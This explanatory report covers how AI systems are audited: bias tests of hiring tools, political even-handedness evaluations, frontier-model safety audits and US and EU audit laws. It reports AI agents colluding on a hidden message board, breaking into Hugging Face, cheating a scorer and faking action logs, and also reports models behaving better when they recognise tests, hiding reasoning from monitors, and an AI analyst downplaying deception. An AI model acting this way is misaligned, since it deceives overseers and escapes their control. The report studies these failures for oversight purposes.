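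Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' later training overcorrected an older bias. They may be right, but their evidence for the older bias comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues had also tested a version of GPT-3.5, on teaching applications, and found that it favoured women and minorities, so the task may matter as much as the model's age.

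Small changes to a task can change how much bias a test finds. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that warned the model not to discriminate. They then added realistic hiring details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings in place, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

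The effect was hard to predict. Three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they were given details about Meta and asked for only a yes or no. The gap vanished when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but deleting it made little difference.

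They also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the bias. In 63 cases Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read only the model's explanations, without comparing its decisions, would have missed the bias. The résumé tests used only 111 résumés, all from information technology, and mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so the 12 points may not apply to other kinds of hiring.

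Karvonen and Marks reduced bias more by changing a model's internal workings than by changing its instructions. They compared the numbers inside the model as it processed text about people of different races and sexes, which showed them roughly how it represented each trait. They then shifted those numbers to a midpoint while the model processed a résumé, and the gaps fell below 2.5 points. An employer that rents a commercial model can't do this because it has no access to the model's internals.

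Keita and colleagues found a bias in favour of men. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides the name and pronouns, the wording also differed, with men's résumés using words like "decisive" where women's used words like "empathetic".

To separate the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns, the researchers took 300 résumés and swapped the wording between the sexes. They tested four models, each playing both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap.

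This resolves some of the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it for interview decisions, but gave men an extra $899 in the main salary study. When the wording was the same for both sexes, it gave men $329 less, a difference that could be chance. The apparent bias towards men came largely from the adjectives rather than the names. An employer should still care about that effect, because real applicants describe themselves in different words.

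An auditor therefore needs to test the employer's own instructions, model version and applicants together, rather than rely on a published study of the model's bias. Borhani, a consultant at Charles River Associates, describes two ways to do this in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025). The auditor can change the group labels on past applications and run them through the system again, which costs little but doesn't show how the system treats new kinds of job or applicant. The auditor can also send pairs of invented applications through the whole hiring process, including the recruiters. This costs more, but it is the only one of these tests that would detect a recruiter ignoring a balanced shortlist.

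### Auditing one decision at a time

An average gap of 3 points between groups doesn't show whether bias affected the decision to reject a particular applicant. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, once with their actual details and once with sex, race, age and close stand-ins for them set to the values of the most favoured group. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

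In Barach's example, an applicant scored 28.1 and failed. Changing the protected traits raised the score to 66.3, enough to pass. The audit then lists the traits that lowered the score so that a person can review the case. The list should carry a warning because it is based on a simplified copy of the scoring model. The three traits listed account for only 21.5 points of the 38.2-point increase.

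The method could save reviewers a lot of time. Barach tested it on census data, treating high income as a successful application, and looked for people who failed only because of their protected traits. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score found 55% of these people, while picking cases by group membership found 6%. But the same calculation both ranked the cases and defined who had been harmed, so the method was almost certain to do well. Barach also trained the scoring models himself, and they were much simpler than a language model.

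Correcting every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The ratio stayed low because education and working hours also differed between the sexes, and the audit treated those as legitimate qualifications.

Language models make this kind of audit harder. A résumé has no single field for sex, so the auditor must rewrite the text. The model may also give different answers to the same question. If it advances a borderline applicant half the time regardless of name, running each version of the résumé once will produce different decisions half the time. An auditor should run both versions repeatedly before telling anyone that they missed an interview because of their name.

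The results for GPT-oss-120b show why individual decisions matter as well as averages. Its average racial gap was close to zero, but changing the name changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total. The model advanced only 13% of applicants in the race test. More than 40% of the White-named applicants it advanced had an otherwise identical Black-named counterpart whom it rejected, and the reverse was about as common. Some of this may be noise, because although Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, Keita and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee identical answers. The model also advanced 45% of applicants in the test for sex, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why this was so much higher than in the race test.

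### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers have adapted matched-pair testing to politics. An auditor might ask a model for a persuasive essay defending the Republicans' health policy, make the same request for the Democrats' policy, and compare the two essays.

The US government gave companies a commercial reason to publish tests for political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors could comply partly by disclosing material such as their evaluations. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of a new test that November to the administration's campaign, although Anthropic had been reporting on political bias in its models since February.

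OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- offering political opinions as its own
- covering one side unfairly
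- refusing without good reason

OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to neutral questions and moderate bias in their answers to charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors.

OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

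Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides. It scored models on even-handedness, meaning whether they helped both sides equally well, and separately counted refusals and mentions of opposing views. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

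The comparison has some weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. The Claude models also had their usual standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Most of the disagreements involved Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so others can rerun the test with a different grader.

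It is harder to settle what the test should measure. Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and other researchers have chosen quite different ones:

- **What users perceive.** Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked users, who overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral.
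- **How predictable each party's writing is.** Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, argue that a fair model should find all parties' texts equally predictable. Ten models found far-right and nationalist texts harder to predict than social-democratic ones. This could affect how well they translate such texts, but it doesn't show which side a model would take in an argument.
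- **Where the model falls on a political quiz.** Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass test in 300 different set-ups. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions moved with the phrasing, language and answer format.
- **Whether it treats countries alike.** *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent conflicts involving different countries. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and another did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%.

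A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might write equally good essays for both parties and still strike most users as left-wing. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading method in several languages and found that models' neutrality changed with the language of the prompt.

Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, and to present several perspectives where experts or the public haven't reached a consensus. But people on opposite sides often disagree about whether a consensus exists, and therefore about which questions need several perspectives. The executive order has the same difficulty. It requires neutrality but singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour, which many Democrats would not consider neutral.

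An auditor for a government buyer can't resolve that dispute, but can ask the buyer to state a definition and then test the model on the work it will do. If an agency wants a chatbot to explain benefits, a high score for persuasive essays is weak evidence. It would be more useful to send the chatbot the same benefits question from users who sound liberal and users who sound conservative, in each language the agency serves, and check that they all get the same correct answer.

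## Auditing frontier models for dangerous behaviour

A chatbot that answers benefits questions correctly for liberals and conservatives alike could still help a user plan a cyberattack. Outside auditors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, look for such dangers. They also check whether models do harmful things nobody asked them to do.

### From invited testers to whole companies

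In most outside testing around 2023, a developer invited a few experts to red-team a model before release, on the developer's terms. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, did its early work under non-disclosure agreements and, by its own account, without the access a proper evaluation needed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything.

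The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. In its first two years or so, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, using tests for knowledge of hacking, chemistry and biology, among other things.

By 2025 outside testers were asking about the company as well as the model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that year, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

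In February and March 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally, rather than at any one model, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power.

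Apollo Research, another testing organisation, explains the reasons for this shift in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so testing the finished product comes too late for some of the worst risks. The risks also depend on whether the company monitors all its agents and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the events of July 2026 support it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

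### What each kind of work can show

In a capability test, the evaluator gives a model tasks and counts how many it solves. A success is good evidence that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the evaluator may have provided poor tools or instructions, or the model may have held back on purpose. METR used an AI reviewer to read GPT-5's reasoning, partly to check whether the model was holding back, and concluded that it probably was not. The reviewer also found many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high.

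Capability tests have themselves become hazardous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people outside the task. It paused its riskiest tests while it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and rethought its test design. On 1 October AISI announced that most of the work could resume (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

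Evaluators use behaviour tests to find out what a model will do when it has a choice. They might write a scenario in which deceiving the user is the easiest way to finish a job, run it 1,000 times and count the deceptions. The resulting rate predicts behaviour in real use only if the model would act the same way there, which has become hard to assume.

To test safeguards, red-teamers try to get a model to do things its developer has forbidden, and record how much effort it takes. AISI timed its red-teamers as they looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system. These times are a rough guide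 to the effort an attack would take, but they depend on the team.

An auditor can also review a developer's own argument that its models are safe enough, though what the review can find depends on what the auditor can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A reviewer with that much access can find gaps in the reasoning, but would need the underlying records to find a false statement of fact. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

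Finally, outsiders can investigate an incident. This provides evidence of something a model did outside an invented scenario, though a single incident can't show how common the behaviour is. In July 2026 METR urged companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Within weeks, METR had the chance to attempt such an investigation.

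### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The resulting METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is 91 pages long.

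Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan had been for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its unedited reasoning. It also arranged conversations with staff.

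Reading all the transcripts in six days would have meant about 72 per person per day, and each was very long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents' model usage was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied this usage free. METR estimated its value at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so OpenAI's own cost was probably lower. METR took no fee. It could have afforded to pay for the usage, since it announced that August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

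OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the message board, and 700 of those joined the attack. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) highlights the report's finding that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. At least one agent refused, reasoning that "this is malicious activity, I should avoid it."

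According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had obtained an answer by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Locking the answers away more securely would not have removed that reason.

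The investigators also found a likely trigger in tasks that can't be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that these make up 30% to 40% of its targets, or about 260 to 350 of the 869 tasks. An agent given one of them can do little except give up or look for a way to cheat.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked entries in the record of their actions. The fakes the team saw were small trials and easy to spot. They seemed mostly aimed at fooling the scorer and only rarely at deceiving people. Even so, an auditor can't treat a transcript as a neutral record if the agent under investigation could alter it.

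### What the investigators couldn't examine

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that no independent body has investigated the later events, which include agents taking over some of OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure on 19 July. The team had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another.

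Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could read what it had done, but they couldn't question it or test their explanation by rerunning it with one thing changed, for example with only solvable tasks. METR's account of the motives therefore relies on what the agents wrote at the time.

OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. One reader commented under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, because the investigators' access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

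That is a fair description of the arrangement, and it gave METR a reason to be gentle. But the published findings don't seem especially gentle, since they describe hundreds of a company's agents conspiring for days inside the company's own test. The narrow scope seems the more serious problem, because OpenAI could keep METR from asking some questions at all and so had no need to edit the answers.

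### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Six months before the incident, Brundage and colleagues had described what a proper audit of a frontier developer should involve. In their definition, outside experts verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

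- people misusing a model, for instance to carry out cyberattacks
- a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend
- theft of a model or of users' data, or tampering with them
- social harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The audit should cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way its managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A released model might pass every test while the company runs a more dangerous one internally with no monitoring.

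They call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What it requires | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
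| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would periodically study in depth matters that change slowly, such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and leave fast-changing software to automated checks. They would also choose their own measures and widen the scope if they found something unexpected.

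The Hugging Face investigation did not meet that last requirement. METR had more access to raw reasoning and to staff than most outside testers had been getting, but it depended on OpenAI for the data, the dates and the list of questions. On this scale, the investigation looks closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

The paper has dozens of authors, and several work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and access if companies adopted what it proposes. Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, doubts that the field is ready. She wrote in a personal capacity that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) she argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make claims precise enough to verify. A financial auditor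 can check a sales figure against invoices, but an AI auditor has no comparable way to check a claim that a model is unlikely to seize control.

Brundage and colleagues agree that an audit needs meaningful standards to audit against, so they and Cotra disagree largely about what should come first. They would start pilot audits now and improve the standards along the way. Cotra fears that standards can't develop while outsiders have to trust opaque judgments, and she wants the evidence made public. Her objection is strongest for audits of a model's intentions and weakest for audits of information security, where companies already hire outsiders to try to break in.

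### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real work could behave better while it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model might look harmless throughout its evaluation and then behave differently in use.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments at Apollo on covert behaviour, meaning harmful actions that a model conceals. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages.

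A simple calculation shows how much evidence an auditor can lose this way. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in real use, recognises a share q of the auditor's tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The auditor will then observe:

observed rate = (1 − q) × r

If the true rate is 5% and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the auditor sees misbehaviour in only 1% of runs.

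A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. An auditor who sees no misbehaviour in n independent runs can usually say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs. If the model recognised 800 of those runs as tests, only the other 200 count as evidence, and the limit rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. In practice the auditor doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised, and if it recognised all of them, a clean result puts no limit on the true rate.

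The 80% figure is realistic. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests and discarded those in which the model mentioned being tested would remove 23 and keep nearly 780 that it could have recognised. The calculation above is a worst case, because a model that can identify a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it.

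Auditors have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to find out what it suspects, but this reasoning is becoming less informative as models learn to do more without writing anything down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them show any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better than older ones at keeping a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

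These results come from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. They show what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out unprompted. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

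### A correspondence test with the auditor's name on it

A model might also react to the person giving the test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, and their co-authors tested for this in *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues). They kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity, which they supplied through details such as an email address. The method is much like the name-swapping tests of hiring software.

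The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were to predict what the model would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. The main runs used Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading.

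With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These shifts are small, and the rate of outright refusals barely changed. The largest overall effects came with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Greenblatt, who had just investigated the Hugging Face attack. With Askell, Claude's confidence that it would act as predicted fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

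The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the fall was still significant in 16 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The reasoning of some older models revealed that they had recognised the user. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, mentioned this in 64% of its traces. The figure was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, yet some still changed their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

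The experiment shows that an auditor who logs in under a real name and a work address may get slightly different answers from those a customer would get, with no sign of this in the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that any model hid dangerous behaviour from a safety researcher. In two of the four tasks, the researchers asked the model for a prediction about itself instead of watching what it did. They also used another AI model to search the reasoning for signs of recognition, and they could see only summaries of the Claude Sonnet models' reasoning, which may have left out some signs.

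### Unannounced samples and access to people

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put this problem to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that, besides using test environments, auditors should find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be observed. An auditor could do that by randomly sampling the model's real work, which contains no staged scenario for it to recognise.

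Steinhardt objected that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." A sample contains only what users have already asked for and the model has already done. If nobody has given the model control of a power station, no sample can show how it would behave there. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. By the 3/n rule, an auditor who wants to rule out behaviour that occurs more than once in a million interactions has to check about three million and find no instances of it.

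The OpenAI incident offers some support for both methods. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so an auditor who sampled training runs that month might have noticed the boards well before the July attack, though only after the agents had started using them. An auditor who had asked in advance what agents would do with an impossible task might have foreseen the trouble. Auditors use the two methods to answer different questions, and a developer with models this capable probably needs both.

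Chiodo also said auditors "need access to people, primarily." Giving an auditor a million documents, he said, has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done. Staff can tell an auditor which documents matter and which warnings were never written down.

He overstates the point, since most of what METR learned about the agents' motives came from transcripts. OpenAI's staff could hardly have explained those motives in an interview, because the company didn't know during the attack that its agents were behind it. Interviews would have been much more useful for the questions METR wasn't allowed to pursue, such as why the safeguards failed and who had noticed what. Auditors who work alongside staff also risk becoming their friends, which matters when choosing auditors.

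### AI agents as auditors

METR used AI to read the large volume of documents it had to review. Developers and evaluators increasingly do the same, because people can't keep up with the volume. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that soaring computing costs are also straining outside testers' budgets, so automation doesn't make the work cheap.

Some of these systems search existing records, as METR's did, while others set up the situations they examine. OpenAI uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour in its models, alongside fixed tests and monitoring of training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit of new models.

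An AI reviewer detected GPT-5's cheating in METR's tests. AISI built a monitor to search transcripts of its own capability tests. AISI reports that one model cheated so persistently on a task that was accidentally impossible that it set off a security alert.

The counts need careful reading, however. Anthropic's audit recorded about 30% more remarks about being tested from Claude Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. An automated count can't distinguish these causes from growing suspicion unless someone checks for them.

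AISI checked its monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, which gives an estimate of how much it misses. If a monitor catches 75 of 100 known cases, its false negative rate is 25%. If it then correctly flags 90 cases in new transcripts, the best estimate of the true number is 90 / 0.75, or 120. That is probably still too low, because people were able to spot the known cases and the monitor may do worse on subtler ones, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

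METR's investigation showed a different weakness in AI readers, which is poor judgement about what they find. One agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it replied that the first may have exaggerated, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. A human investigator would be unlikely to accept approval from accomplices as a defence.

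METR had no specific evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. But most of its analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR called its AI analysts "often-unreliable" and wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. Using a second copy of the same model to check the first offers little protection, since both may make the same excuses.

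A model from another developer would have been a better check, for the same reason that Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade its test of political bias. Commenters on LessWrong asked why METR hadn't used Claude. METR's report doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would have let a competitor's model read the transcripts.

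## Laws that require independent auditors, and who may serve as one

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose to invite METR to investigate and set the limits of the inquiry. A law could take both decisions away from the company. No US law yet requires a frontier developer to admit an outside auditor, but Illinois has passed one that will from 2028. In the autumn of 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors sooner.

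### Platform audits in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms, including social media and search engines, to pay for an independent audit every year if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Big accounting firms won much of the work, and EY audited both Google and Meta.

The Act bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold that platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, or if it has already audited the platform for ten years running. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

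The auditors also have to make the difficult judgement of whether a platform's measures against risks such as the spread of illegal content are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. A platform could do everything it said it would and still fail the audit if the auditor decides that the measures don't work.

### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Supporters of compulsory audits in the United States failed several times before they succeeded. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York then passed narrower laws. Advocates wanted those to require audits too, but neither final law did, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under both laws, large developers only have to describe how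 they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act.

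The Act's requirements for auditors are more detailed than those in New York City's law on hiring tools. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings.

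The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the Act, assess the company's internal controls, describe the method and list any conflicts of interest. A named lead auditor signs it.

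Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see that version. If the attorney general suspects that the developer has redacted something important, the state may have to seek the original through an investigation or a lawsuit.

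The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, and for later ones up to $3 million. Failing to hire an auditor counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.2% of that revenue, so fear of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the penalty.

### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit.

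The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and application requirements. It doesn't have to approve any IVOs by then.

An applicant must show its qualifications and the tests it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical skill and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge that company market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending IVOs that account for factors such as conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

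Earlier drafts of the law went further. A 2025 version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have had private bodies certify that developers exercised "heightened care" and withdraw certification from models that fell short. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The same document lists Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, as the bill's sponsor. The final law has no commission and doesn't give IVOs the power to approve or block a model.

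A developer might still hire an IVO because an audit could help it defend itself in court. Under SB 813, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. This could reward careful companies, but it could also encourage companies to look for the easiest recognised standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

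The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in the state without registering. SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses it the same way, a voluntary study of a model's hacking ability would probably not require the auditor to register.

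According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't take on a client if they have a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards. The legislature's summary of the final law mentions only the audit period, so an auditor could apparently give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

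BABL AI, which sells audits, supported an early version of AB 1405, and its founder testified for it. Registration could make the company's work more credible and keep out careless competitors. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include companies that might have to undergo audits, opposed the bill.

### Promises to the White House

Congress hasn't passed an audit requirement for frontier developers. DLA Piper says Congress is considering independent audits and cites the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members. Under the Illinois law, a developer could comply by following a federal standard instead, but only if the state's emergency management agency had judged that standard substantially equivalent.

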